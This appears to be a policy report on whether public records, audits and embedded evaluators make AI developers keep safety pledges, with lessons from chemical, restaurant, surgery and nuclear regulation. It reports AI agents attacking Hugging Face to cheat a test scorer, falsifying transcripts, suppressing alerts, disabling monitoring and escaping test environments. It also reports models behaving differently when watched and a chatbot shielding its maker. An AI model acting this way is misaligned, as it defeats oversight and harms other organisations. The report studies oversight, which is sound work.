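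This shows no visible penalty, but it cannot rule one out, because nobody knows how fast Anthropic would have grown if it had kept the commitment. Its run rate was growing by about 50% a month. If dropping the pledge cost Anthropic 5% of its revenue, or roughly $2.5 billion a year, it reached $47 billion about four days later than it otherwise would have. No outsider could detect a delay that small, particularly when the Pentagon dispute was attracting new customers at the same time. About 80% of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of the year also came from metered use, according to Freedom Bunker, so revenue could rise quickly because existing customers ran more work, even if some potential customers stayed away.

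OpenAI's recent fundraising difficulties could look like a penalty for the summer's incidents, but its finances could also explain them. By December it was struggling to raise $20 billion at a valuation of $1.25 trillion, after planning to raise $30 billion at $1.4 trillion. It had lost about $13.5 billion from operations in the previous quarter, compared with $567 million at Anthropic. An investor could prefer Anthropic on those numbers without considering either company's safety framework.

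Investors do not always punish delay. Anthropic's shares rose when it postponed training its next model, though one day's trading in a newly listed company is weak evidence.

### When staff object

Publicity worked fastest in a case that concerned employees. On 17 May 2024 the news site Vox reported that OpenAI had departing staff sign an agreement never to criticise the company. Even acknowledging the agreement violated it, and anyone who refused to sign could lose all their vested equity (shares they had already earned). Vox estimated that this equity was likely worth millions of dollars (quoted in Willison, 2024).

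In a post reproduced in Pixel Envy's *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees*, Altman replied that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity, but that the provision should never have been in its documents. He said he had not known about it and was embarrassed. On 23 May, six days after the first report, the company confirmed that it was releasing most former employees from their non-disparagement agreements, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024). It also promised to remove the non-disparagement clause from its standard paperwork, according to a statement carried by NBC Los Angeles, but kept obligations that bound both sides.

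Getting OpenAI to remove the clause was much easier than making a developer pause. The terms were in writing, so OpenAI could not plausibly reinterpret them. Current employees, whom OpenAI needed, could see that the threat applied to their own shares. Removing the clause also did not slow OpenAI in its race with competitors. The six days are counted from publication. Until someone talked, the ban on mentioning the agreement had kept it out of the public record. The outcome makes it safer for former staff to reveal a broken safety pledge, although this case did not involve one.

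Open letters involve many more people, but each of them gives up less. During the Pentagon dispute, hundreds of employees at Google and OpenAI asked their companies to refuse the same demands Anthropic had refused (Engadget, *Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter in 'solidarity' with Anthropic*). OpenAI made its deal anyway. Altman then promised an amendment that met part of the employees' demand, but there is no way to separate their influence from that of the users who were deleting the app.

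A larger letter, "Pacing the Frontier", appeared on 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, reports that the letter's signatories asked the US government to help build the tools needed to slow AI development if that ever became necessary. Willison (2026) reports that 1,324 people signed, including OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki.

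The letter shows that concern is widespread inside the companies, but it was not a punishment. Signing a letter puts little pressure on managers who agree with it. The letter accused no developer of breaking a pledge, and OpenAI responded that it hoped to contribute to the work, according to Zvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reported that Altman had meanwhile said the industry might have to pace development.

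Staff can take the more drastic step of resigning. Jan Leike, who had co-led OpenAI's work on controlling future AI systems, left in May 2024 and wrote publicly that safety had taken second place to products. But no good study compares departures, or the number and quality of job applicants, before and after a developer breaks a pledge. Resignations can backfire by removing people who would have pressed the company to keep its next promise.

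### Governments as customers and as regulators

The Pentagon's response to Anthropic is the clearest case of an audience punishing a developer for keeping its limits. The contract was worth less than 2% of the company's annual run rate at the time. The larger threat came in early March, when the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk. Fortune (2026) reports that the company was losing big partnerships with defence contractors, even as it claimed more than a million consumer sign-ups a day. Anthropic challenged the designation in court.

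In June, three days after Fable 5 launched, according to The Next Web, the US government ordered Anthropic to shut down its two most powerful models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, over a disputed jailbreak. No boycott has come close to taking a developer's best products off the market in a week, so governments can clearly do a developer enough harm to deter it. But neither this order nor the Pentagon's action against Anthropic enforced a pledge. The Pentagon objected to limits that Anthropic had kept, and the June order concerned a possible weakness in its models. Anthropic also has the best grade in the AI Safety Index, so the two actions give competitors little reason to think that a good record brings official favour.

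Voters could push governments to look more closely at the record. In the Generation Lab survey, only 8% of young Americans wanted no regulation of AI. But the voters in the Veleonis survey were thinking mainly of jobs, misinformation, and the water and electricity that data centres use. Pressure over those concerns may produce new rules without any developer facing consequences for a broken promise. No good study has shown how often a developer's record leads to official inquiries or purchasing decisions.

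### The broken pledge or the visible event

Anthropic's refusal came in the same week that it ended its pause commitment. Digiday's *In graphic detail* concluded that the public was responding to "the fight it can see". It cites data from the analytics company Pulsar, in which a score for how positively people discussed Anthropic rose from 61.2 to 63.9 out of 100, while OpenAI's fell from 55.5 to 49.3. Approval of the refusal outweighed any disapproval of Anthropic for ending the commitment. This comparison is rough, because the end of the commitment might have drawn more attention in a quieter week.

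Customers do not reliably penalize developers for visible trouble either. OpenAI gained business customers after the Hugging Face attack, and in The Next Web's view, the June shutdown helped Claude's popularity with consumers more than it hurt it. Users do complain when a product gets worse for them. *Expectation, Backlash, Recovery, and Excitement* (2026), a study of Reddit discussions, found that Claude 4.1 was the only Anthropic release after which the mood worsened, and that a new weekly usage limit was one of the two main themes of discussion.

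Research on the consequences of AI failures tends to start from incidents, which makes broken pledges hard to study. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026) matches 1,901 incidents with companies' filings to the American securities regulator and looks for consequences such as recalls, lawsuits and changes of management. *From Incidents to Insights* (2025) examines 48 incidents that drew a formal response from the organisation allegedly responsible. A developer that skipped a promised test would appear in neither dataset if no incident followed.

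Customers who ask a chatbot about its maker may also get a softened version of the record. *Corporate Loyalty* (2026) tested 21 models from seven companies on 206 negative news stories and found that some play down their own makers' controversies. It found no evidence of this for Alibaba, Google or Meta. In one of its more extreme examples, the answer advised the user against boycotting OpenAI or using its products materially less. We don't know whether such answers change what customers do, but customers see them while deciding how to react.

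## How public records worked in other industries

Nobody has measured how much business an AI developer loses by breaking a safety pledge. Companies in other industries have made public promises and published records for decades, and in some of those industries researchers could compare what companies did with what they had promised.

### Responsible Care

In 1984 a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people and damaged the reputation of the chemical industry. Five years later the industry's main American trade association launched Responsible Care, a set of principles and codes that every member had to adopt. According to King and Lenox's *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), the codes listed over 100 management practices but set no limits on pollution. A company could meet the requirement to keep reducing waste by using less paper in its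 offices. Each company assessed its own progress every year, and its chief executive signed the result. The association could expel members that persistently ignored the codes, but it had never done so.

King and Lenox could test the programme because a separate law required large chemical plants to report their toxic releases, whether or not their owners were members. They followed 3,606 plants from 1987 to 1996, weighted each chemical by its toxicity, and compared each plant's emissions with those expected for its size and line of business. Companies with dirtier plants were more likely to join. In one type of analysis, members then improved more slowly than other companies. In another, based on companies that joined or left during the period, the difference was not statistically significant. King and Lenox therefore hesitate to say the programme did harm, but are more confident that members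 did not improve faster than non-members.

The industry's total toxicity-weighted emissions fell by nearly half over the same period, so a member could truthfully report a large reduction while doing no better than companies that had made no commitment.

These comparisons could still mislead if companies joined because their pollution was unusually hard to reduce. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013), in *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, address this by using conditions at a company's other plants to predict whether it joins. For example, local pressure on a Dow plant in New Jersey may persuade Dow to join, but it should not directly change emissions at a Dow plant in Louisiana. The method fails if Dow applies what it learns in New Jersey to Louisiana. Across 3,278 plants between 1988 and 2001, they estimate that membership raised toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9%. The average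 plant was cutting its pollution by 4% a year, so this would cancel more than three years of reductions.

The size of this effect is uncertain. *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, a working-paper version of the study, found no average reduction in pollution relative to output, and found an increase of 7–9% in only some analyses. Neither version found that the pledge made the average plant cleaner.

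The programme may have worked better against accidents. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran (2013), in *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents*, estimate that membership prevented about 3 accidents per 100 plants each year, a reduction of 69%. A second method, which matches members with similar non-members, puts the reduction at only 0.66 accidents per 100 plants. One plausible reason for the contrast with pollution is that an explosion destroys the company's own equipment and injures its own staff, so companies will follow good advice on preventing explosions even without a penalty.

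### What outside certification added

In 2002 the association announced that outside auditors would have to certify every member. The requirement took effect in 2005, and members had until the end of 2007 to comply. This should have been a good test of whether publicity works once independent auditors check the claims.

*Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna, 2019) compared members with non-members before and after the change, using data from 821 plants between 1996 and 2010, and found no discernible effect on emissions. *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2018) found no significant effect on accidents at 1,136 plants over the same period.

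The auditors' task probably explains much of this. According to Vidovic, Khanna and Delgado (2013), a draft of the emissions study, certification required a company to have a system for setting and pursuing environmental goals but did not set a level of emissions. Certification also had less to change because the law covered 75% of the original Responsible Care activities by 2002, up from 13% in 1988. An audit of an AI developer's procedures could have the same weakness if nobody tested whether the developer's safeguards worked.

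### Publishing emissions without limiting them

The Toxics Release Inventory, the law that gave researchers their data, is also a test of whether publicity changes companies' behavior. Since 1987 it has required American factories to tell the Environmental Protection Agency how much of each listed chemical they release. It does not require them to release less, but reported releases fell by more than 45% between 1988 and 1994.

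The EPA published the first figures in June 1989. *Pollution as News* (Hamilton, 1995) found that journalists were more likely to write about companies with higher figures, and that the companies that reported figures lost an average of $4.1 million in market value the day the figures came out. *Information as Regulation* (Konar and Cohen, 1997) found that the companies whose shares fell most later cut their emissions more than others in their industries. The two studies suggest that investors punished bad records and that companies cut their emissions in response.

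Bui (2005), in *Public Disclosure of Private Information as a Tool for Regulating Environmental Emissions*, found a flaw in the share-price evidence. Such studies usually treat each company's result as independent, but the news about all these companies came out on the same day, so anything else that depressed oil shares that day would affect every oil company's result. Once Bui corrected for this, the effect for petroleum companies was no longer significant. The effect may still exist in other industries. Massier and Römer (2012), in *On the Obligation to Provide Environmental Information in the 21st century*, used a model that allows for a shared date and found that German companies' shares fell when a European emission register appeared.

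Bui also doubts that publicity was the main reason refineries became cleaner. Their toxic emissions fell as they spent more on controlling ordinary air pollution, which the law already limited, and emissions were lower in states that set their own goals for toxic chemicals. She thinks publishing the figures worked mainly because state and local governments used them to regulate.

Share prices may fall because investors expect fines and clean-up costs rather than because a company has lost trust. Cohen (2001), in *Information as a Policy Instrument in Protecting the Environment*, accepts that the inventory changed companies' conduct but doubts that bad environmental news causes a separate loss of reputation. Karpoff, Lott and Wehrly (2005) studied this question using 478 violations between 1980 and 2000. Mirova's *The Reputational Penalties for Environmental Violations* explains that they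 compared the fall in share prices at the first press report with the fines documented for 148 of the cases. They concluded that the losses were about as large as the legal penalties, which suggests that lost reputation explains little of the fall.

Karpoff, Lee and Martin (2008) estimated that companies caught falsifying their accounts lost over seven times as much through damage to their reputations as through legal penalties. Deceived investors can demand a higher return or refuse to invest again, but people who live near a polluting factory often buy nothing from its owner and so have no business to withdraw. For the same reason, reputation is likely to protect an AI developer's customers better than people who don't use its products.

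### Figures supplied by the polluter

Factories estimate their own releases, and outsiders have repeatedly found errors. Marchi and Hamilton (2006), in *Assessing the Accuracy of Self-Reported Data*, compared the inventory with readings from EPA air monitors and found that the monitors did not always show the large reductions factories had reported. When ProPublica (2025) made a similar comparison, the EPA acknowledged a "discrepancy". Part of the reported decline in releases may therefore not have occurred.

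Errors can also make a company look worse than it is. ProPublica once sent a reporter to investigate apparently dangerous emissions in Portland, but the figures turned out to be wrong. King and Lenox acknowledge the same problem in their study, where members of Responsible Care would have looked dirtier than they were if they reported more carefully than other companies.

Self-reporting can become more accurate, as Zahren, Iverson and colleagues (2014) found for lead in *Evidence That the Accuracy of Self-Reported Lead Emissions Data Improved*, though they describe the improvement as a puzzle. The EPA compares the inventory with factories' separate reports on water pollution and contacts factories whose figures differ widely. Independent measurement can also fail if companies know when it will happen. E&E News' *Watchdog warns industry could foil air pollution monitors* reports that the EPA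 had posted the schedules of its intermittent monitors online. The agency's inspector general warned that this let companies adjust their emissions on monitoring days, though the review found no proof that any particular site had done so.

### Grades in restaurant windows

Restaurant hygiene should be an easy case for public records. In 1998 Los Angeles County began requiring restaurants to display a letter grade based on a county inspection. Customers see the grade just before they decide whether to eat there, and they bear the risk themselves.

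*The Effect of Information on Product Quality* (Jin and Leslie, 2003) found that restaurants' inspection scores rose after Los Angeles introduced hygiene grades, and that their revenue became sensitive to the grades. It also compared hospital admissions for foodborne illness in Los Angeles with those in the rest of California, and estimated that the grades had reduced admissions by 20%. The grades became one of the most cited successes of public disclosure.

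The health result did not hold up when researchers re-examined it. Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader (2019), in *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading*, showed that California's largest salmonella outbreak on record had hit the south of the state before the grades were introduced. As the outbreak subsided, illness fell in Los Angeles but also in neighbouring counties that had not changed their grading. The higher inspection scores are also weaker evidence than they seem, because scores bunched at 90, the lowest score that earned an A, and some inspectors may have rounded up. The evidence that customers cared about the grades is stronger than the evidence that the grades made anyone healthier.

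### Surgeons who avoided sick patients

In the early 1990s New York and Pennsylvania began publishing death rates for heart-bypass surgery, adjusted for how ill the patients were. New York's adjusted death rate fell by 41% between 1989 and 1992, which seemed to be a great success.

A surgeon can improve a public record by operating better or by refusing risky patients. Dranove, Kessler and colleagues (2003), in *Is More Information Better?*, therefore studied all elderly heart attack patients, including those who had no surgery. They compared changes in New York and Pennsylvania, which published report cards, with changes in other states. After publication, surgeons in the two states operated on healthier patients than before. Hospitals became better matched to their patients, but costs rose and the sickest patients did worse. They conclude that the report cards did more harm than good, at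 least in the short run.

Adjusting for illness did not stop surgeons from avoiding risky patients, because a surgeon can see signs of risk that the statistics omit. The surgeons behaved much like Ely and Välimäki's mechanic, who avoided necessary repairs to protect his reputation. The study also suggests counting the cases that a good record can leave out as a remedy. For an AI developer, these would include tests it planned but never ran and models it used internally but never released.

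### Who pays the checker

Rating agencies assess the risk that a borrower will not repay its bonds, and since the 1970s borrowers have paid most of the agencies' fees. *Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2012) studied this change. Moody's began charging borrowers in 1970, while Standard & Poor's charged investors until 1974. Between those dates, Moody's gave higher ratings to the same bonds. Once Standard & Poor's charged borrowers too, its ratings rose to match. Its need to keep investors' trust was evidently not enough to prevent the increase.

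The best evidence on how to fix the problem comes from a randomised trial in the Indian state of Gujarat, which Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) describe in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*. Factories there had to hire an auditor to measure their pollution and report to the state regulator. The auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulates, when the true figure was 59%, so they caught at most 12% of violators.

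The trial covered 473 plants over two years. For about half of them, chosen at random, the researchers changed the auditor's position in several ways:

- The researchers assigned auditors to plants at random.
- A central fund paid every auditor the same fee.
- Other technicians repeated some of the measurements without warning.
- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were accurate.

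Auditors working under the new rules were 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant met a pollution limit. The plants then cut their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations, and the dirtiest plants made most of the reduction. Auditing firms that worked under both the old and new rules reported more truthfully under the new ones, so the improvement did not depend on finding more honest auditors. The trial cannot show which rule change mattered most, because the researchers introduced most of the changes together.

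The audit reports went to the regulator, not the public. Because the regulator could fine or close a plant, an honest report could harm a polluter even if no customer read it.

### Confidential ratings in nuclear power

After the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island power station, American nuclear utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations. The institute rates each plant after an inspection by a team that includes staff from other utilities. It does not publish the ratings, but the utilities' chief executives learn them at a closed meeting, where a poor rating is embarrassing. The industry's mutual insurer also considers the ratings when it sets premiums.

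The political scientist Joseph Rees judged the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations highly successful in *Hostages of Each Other* (1994). Unplanned automatic shutdowns fell from about seven per reactor in 1980 to fewer than two by the early 1990s. But every nuclear utility joined, so there is no comparison group, and government regulation had also become stricter after the Three Mile Island accident.

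Outside pressure reinforced the effect of embarrassment. King and Lenox note that the institute twice gave the federal regulator its own assessment of a plant, and in one case the regulator ordered a shutdown. The utilities also had strong reasons to care about each other's conduct, because another serious accident could have turned the public against every plant. Under American law, all reactor operators share the cost if an accident exceeds the plant's own insurance. The utilities competed very little, since most sold electricity at regulated prices in their own territory, so they lost almost nothing by telling each other how to prevent accidents.

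### Features of the systems that worked

| Record | What the checker examined | Who checked | Who could act | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Responsible Care before certification | Management practices | The company | A trade association that never expelled anyone | No fall in pollution, probably fewer accidents |
| Responsible Care after certification | Management systems | Outside auditors | The same association | No discernible further effect |
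| Toxics Release Inventory | Quantities released | Mostly the company | Governments, investors, local groups | Large reported falls, partly due to other rules |
| Restaurant grades | Hygiene | County inspectors | Customers | Customers reacted, health benefit unproven |
| Surgery report cards | Deaths after surgery | State agencies | Patients and their doctors | Surgeons avoided risky patients |
| Gujarat after the reform | Pollution | Auditors whom the plant neither chose nor paid | The regulator | More honest reports, less pollution |
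| Nuclear ratings | How the plant operates | Peers | Other utilities, the insurer, the regulator | Fewer shutdowns, cause uncertain |

Independent certification did not measurably help Responsible Care, probably because it concerned paperwork more than pollution. Heart surgery records measured the right outcome, but that was not enough because surgeons could choose which cases entered the record. Gujarat's reform combined a measurable outcome, a checker who had no reason to please the plant, and a regulator able to punish the plant. It is also the only one of these systems that researchers tested in a randomised trial.

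Publicity seems to matter less than might be expected. Gujarat's auditors and the nuclear inspectors reported privately to people with the power to act, while the restaurant grades reached the whole public and have no proven effect on health. This is compatible with Andrew King's finding in *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?* (Tuck School of Business) that effective programmes evaluate compliance impartially and rely on campaign groups or the threat of regulation to discipline members. He adds that they need a forum for changing their rules, which matters in a field that moves as fast as AI.

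Ratings can influence how companies behave. A study of thousands of public companies by Sharkey and Bromley, summarised by The Society Pages, found that companies with more competitors in a well-known set of ratings were more likely to reduce their toxic emissions. The effect depended on how strictly the government oversaw the industry, so the study does not show that ratings can replace regulation.

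### How AI development differs

AI has only a handful of leading developers, which should make it easier to inspect all of them and for each to notice what the others do. This makes it more like nuclear power than chemicals. But the developers compete intensely, and a safety team that shares its methods may also show rivals how to build a better model. A small field also makes any system of checks harder to evaluate. King and Lenox could compare members of Responsible Care with more than a thousand other companies, but a scheme that covered every leading AI developer would leave no comparison group.

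The speed of AI development is a more serious difference. When Cohen wrote, the EPA took up to 18 months to release a year's emission figures. That delay is tolerable for a chemical plant that operates much the same way for decades, but an AI developer may replace its best model several times in 18 months. Responsible Care certificates last three years, by which time an AI audit would describe systems that nobody uses. AI measurements also go out of date in a way that pounds of lead do not, because a test that was difficult for last year's model may be useless for assessing this year's.

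Outsiders can also measure much less of what an AI developer does than of what a factory or restaurant does. Monitors can detect emissions outside a factory's fence, and a health inspector can walk into a kitchen. But a developer can use a powerful model internally for months without leaving any sign that an outsider could detect. Checking that use requires access to the company's own records, which is why most proposals to audit AI developers include such access.

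Finally, the harms that matter most may be rare and very large. A busy hospital performs hundreds of bypass operations a year, enough for its death rate to be informative. But suppose a careless AI developer has a 2% chance of causing a disaster each year and a careful one has a 0.2% chance. After ten years, the careless developer still has an 82% chance of a clean record, compared with 98% for the careful one. An observer who initially gave a developer a 50% chance of being careful would raise that to only about 55% after ten clean years.

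Serious nuclear accidents are too rare to provide a basis for comparing plants, so the industry also counts smaller, more frequent failures, such as unplanned shutdowns. AI developers could similarly count cases in which a model exceeded its permissions or a user got past a safety filter, though observers would have to allow for how hard each developer had looked for them.

Fines and lawsuits can also achieve less when disasters are rare, because a company cannot pay more than it owns. Shared liability gives every nuclear operator a financial reason to worry about the worst-run plant in the country. An AI disaster might lead to regulation of all developers, but no comparable scheme would make the others help pay for the damage.

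## Outside inspection, and what came to light without it

There are enough cases of models exceeding their permissions to count, but outsiders can count only those that somebody reports. The table covers four cases from 2026 in which developers' models got into other organisations' systems.

| Incident | When it happened | When the company knew | When outsiders learned of it | Who disclosed it first |
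|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agents and Hugging Face | 11–13 July | 20 July | 16 July (the attack), 21 July (OpenAI's role) | Hugging Face |
| OpenAI agent and an Australian Medicare portal | June | By September | September | OpenAI, to the Australian government |
| Anthropic's test breaches | From April | By 30 July | 30 July | Anthropic |
| Google's test breach | May | By September | September | The press, after which Google confirmed it |

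The Hugging Face attack became public the fastest, and the victim reported it. Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) dates OpenAI's own announcement to 21 July, about ten days after the attack began. In the other three cases, outsiders waited roughly two to five months to learn what had happened.

### Late news and missing cases

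Each delay includes the time a company took to notice the problem and the time it then took to tell anyone. Most of the dates above do not show how long each step took, but the two steps call for different remedies. A reporting deadline can make a company disclose a known problem sooner, but it does nothing about a problem the company has not noticed.

Companies overlook serious problems. According to the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic disclosed an eleven-month gap in its safety filters. The gap affected its assessment of known chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic had not noticed the gap earlier, so it may have sincerely believed that it was fully keeping a pledge when it was not. Nobody could have found the gap by reading the company's published policy.

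Monitoring systems can also fail when a model misbehaves. In March a METR employee spent three weeks attacking some of the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its own agents, and found several new vulnerabilities. METR lists a similar exercise at OpenAI in October, with similar results. According to a lawsuit California later filed against OpenAI, the company also reported that month that agents it used internally had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring.

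Delay weakens deterrence even if the news eventually arrives. In the repeated-game inequality, a patient developer under good monitoring kept its commitment as long as the gain from breaking it was worth no more than 5.3 periods of trust. If news of its conduct arrives two periods later, that limit falls to at most 3.9. For an impatient developer, the limit falls from 0.81 to 0.18. A period is the interval between major releases, so a five-month delay could plausibly cover two. The true limits are lower than these figures, because a developer that expects to lose its reputation soon has little reason to keep its other pledges in the meantime.

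The detection rate can't be calculated from these cases because nobody knows how many there were in total. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* reports that OpenAI told the state it had lost control of autonomous agents more than 80 times during testing. If there had been exactly 80 cases and the public had known about five, the rate would be 6%. But OpenAI counted only cases it noticed and classified as a loss of control. The count also doesn't measure broken pledges, since a model can escape its test environment even if the developer took every precaution it had promised.

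A second, independent search could help estimate the total number of cases. Suppose a company finds 80 cases in its logs, and an outside team searching the same logs finds 20, of which 16 are on the company's list. This suggests that the company found about 80% of the cases, and that there are about 100 in total. Ecologists estimate animal populations in much the same way. The estimate will be too low if both teams miss the same well-hidden cases, but it is better than assuming that the company found everything. The second search requires access to the logs, which outsiders normally don't have.

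### What each kind of access allows

The case for giving outsiders such access predates the current pledges. In *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (2020), Brundage, Avin and colleagues argued that developers should make claims that others can verify, and proposed ways to do this, including third-party audits, rewards for people who find faults, and shared records of incidents.

Miles Brundage now leads the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI). Its *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) argues that publishing more documents cannot settle whether a developer's claims are true, because some relevant details are legitimately confidential and others need expert interpretation. The paper proposes four AI Assurance Levels so that readers can tell how much confidence an audit deserves. The levels rise from an audit of particular systems over a limited time to continuous verification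 that should work even if the developer tries to deceive the auditors.

The access that an outsider has largely determines which claims it can check:

| Access | What outsiders can check | What they may still miss |
|---|---|---|
| Published documents | Whether a promised document exists and what it says | Whether it is true and complete |
| A released model | What the model can do and how well its safeguards resist attack | Models that the company uses only internally |
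| A model before release | Whether it has dangerous abilities, while there is still time to delay it | What it did during training and earlier internal use |
| Internal records and staff interviews | Whether the evidence supports the company's claims | Records that the company withholds, and later events |
| Continuing presence | Whether the company follows its policies in daily work | Anything outside the agreed scope |

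Scorecards rely mainly on published documents. Testing a model before its release can reveal much more. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) says that outside tests help validate safety claims and protect against blind spots. But evaluators usually get limited time and information, and a good result shows only how the model behaved during the test. Apollo Research and OpenAI found that models behave differently when they are aware of being evaluated. A model may also do harm before the tests begin, as the Hugging Face attack showed.

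Investigating such an incident takes much more access than a routine test. According to The Decoder, METR thinks investigators need to be able to run the models involved and reproduce their behaviour, read complete transcripts, interview staff, and search the training data for similar incidents. In a more thorough investigation, investigators would also retrain models without parts of that data to see whether those parts had contributed to the behaviour.

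Even very deep access may not help if the developer chooses what to show. Suppose a developer does ten training runs and inspectors examine two, with a 90% chance of finding any breach in a run they examine. If the inspectors choose the runs at random and the developer cannot predict their choice, a breach in any given run has an 18% chance of being found. With no false alarms, the patient developer in the repeated-game inequality would then forgo a gain from a breach worth up to 1.6 periods of trust. If the developer picks the runs and keeps its breaches out of them, the chance of discovery is zero.

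### The Hugging Face investigation

METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, have published the most detailed independent public account of an AI incident so far. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes six days of work at OpenAI's offices over three visits. OpenAI had planned only the first visit. It invited the investigators back to clarify questions about the data, and then again to give them a more complete set of transcripts after they had pointed out gaps.

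They examined more than 70,000 messages and files the agents had posted to a shared message board, and about 1,300 records of individual agents' actions and reasoning. OpenAI had meant to isolate the agents from one another, but about 1,200 communicated through the board, and about 700 joined the attack. The agents seem to have been trying mainly to learn how their test's automated scorer worked so that they could cheat it, rather than to steal the answers.

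The finding that may matter most to anyone who wants to inspect AI developers is that agents had successfully falsified parts of roughly 7% of the transcripts Wijk and colleagues evaluated. All the falsifications they saw were small, but an auditor who treats a company's logs as a neutral record could be misled even if the company is completely honest.

OpenAI limited the outside investigation to seven questions and the period from 26 June to 13 July. This excluded earlier incidents in training, a later compromise of OpenAI's infrastructure, the quality of OpenAI's own investigation, and its plans to prevent a repeat. Wijk and colleagues did not see OpenAI's report before publication, so they could not check its claims. They also relied heavily on AI agents to analyse the transcripts, and warn that these agents were often unreliable.

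OpenAI could redact any non-public information except a general description of the terms. It limited direct quotations of the agents' reasoning to thirty, while the investigators' private report contained over 100. Wijk and colleagues nevertheless state that, except where noted, the redactions removed nothing important to their conclusions. This statement lets readers tell a harmless redaction from one that hides the main finding, although they still have to trust the people who make it.

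METR took no payment from OpenAI, though it accepted credits for using OpenAI's models and used roughly $400,000 worth on the work. Wijk and colleagues say they were aware that a harsh report could discourage developers from inviting investigators in future, and that this affected some of their judgement calls in drafting and redaction. They stand by their conclusions, but their account shows that an evaluator can be under pressure to be lenient even when nobody pays it.

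### Outside reviews of Anthropic's Risk Reports

METR first reviewed Anthropic's case for the safety of its models in October 2025. This was a different task from investigating an incident. METR examined Anthropic's pilot report on the risk that a model would sabotage the company's work. According to METR (2025), Anthropic provided an unredacted version of the report, internal documents and written answers, and let METR interview key employees. The documents included a draft critique by Anthropic's own stress-testing team. Without access to it, an outsider would not have known whether the company's staff found its argument convincing.

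METR acknowledged that its process would not be robust against a developer that tried to game it. Such a developer could choose favorable documents and brief its employees before the interviews. The review was therefore a good check for honest mistakes and weak arguments, but a poor one for deliberate deception.

In March 2026 METR reviewed Anthropic's sabotage report for Claude Opus 4.6. It had the unredacted text, and it assessed the scope of the redactions and Anthropic's stated reasons for them. METR published one version of its review for the report as it stood on 11 February and another for a revised draft, which it received on 3 March and expected Anthropic to publish in similar form.

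METR was more critical of the section on automated research in Anthropic's February Risk Report. Its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* says that the report does not adequately support its conclusion about the risk of a model automating AI research. METR had seen five passages missing from the public version, a draft of an internal review, and answers to more than two dozen questions. As with the sabotage report, METR expected Anthropic to revise the public text. This is good evidence that outside review can find faults in a company's reasoning and lead it to plan corrections, but it does not show that Anthropic would have delayed a model because of a bad review.

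The reviews also take time. Anthropic published its second Risk Report on 14 August. METR published its review of the section on misalignment 67 days later, on 20 October, and its review of the section on automated research 83 days after the report, on 5 November. Before either review appeared, METR had already published its pre-release evaluation of a newer model, Claude Opus 5.5, on 22 September. A careful review of the last report may therefore come too late to inform a decision about the next model.

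No single reviewer has checked the whole 186-page report. The biosecurity non-profit SecureBio is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons. Dividing the review makes sense because few organisations have experts in both misalignment and weapons, but each team could assume that another has checked a safeguard that both teams' conclusions depend on.

### Embedded evaluators since September

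An embedded evaluator is an outside assessor who works inside a developer with continuing access to its models, staff and records. In September 2026 Anthropic committed to admitting such evaluators, and Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same with "employee-like access". By December, only Anthropic had given anyone access close to this description.

Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that six METR employees received company hardware, office space and access to internal systems roughly equivalent to that of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. Customer data, legally privileged information and model architecture remain off limits. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) reports that employees may otherwise talk to METR as they would to a colleague working on alignment risk. Such conversations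 matter because many problems come up in them before anyone writes them down.

Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings on its risks, incidents and practices. It can require redactions in narrow categories agreed in advance, and METR can say publicly whether it thinks the redactions were justified. Earlier the same week, Reuters had reported that Anthropic and OpenAI were seeking significant control over what reviewers could publish, out of concern for trade secrets. A person familiar with the talks said Anthropic had since become more open.

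METR is the only evaluator on the highest of Anthropic's three tiers. Evaluators on the middle tier get less information but, like METR, can publish without Anthropic's approval. SecureBio, on the lowest tier, carries out a narrow review and needs Anthropic's permission to publish it. Anthropic is also working with Faculty, an AI business owned by the consultancy Accenture.

OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with four organisations on 16 November. The table compares their terms with METR's at Anthropic.

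| Evaluator and developer | Work | Access | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Risks, incidents and company practices | Six staff with access close to an employee's | No veto, narrow redactions that METR can criticise |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Whether models try to subvert controls, and whether anyone could detect it | Six staff for four months, limited to agreed models, periods and questions | Two reports, with redactions of confidential information |
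| METR at OpenAI | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run | Model versions, transcripts and monitoring records from that run | Allowed after OpenAI redacts confidential information |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Quality of OpenAI's tests for misalignment | Six weeks with a handful of models and selected tests | Own report, but no results on internal-only models |
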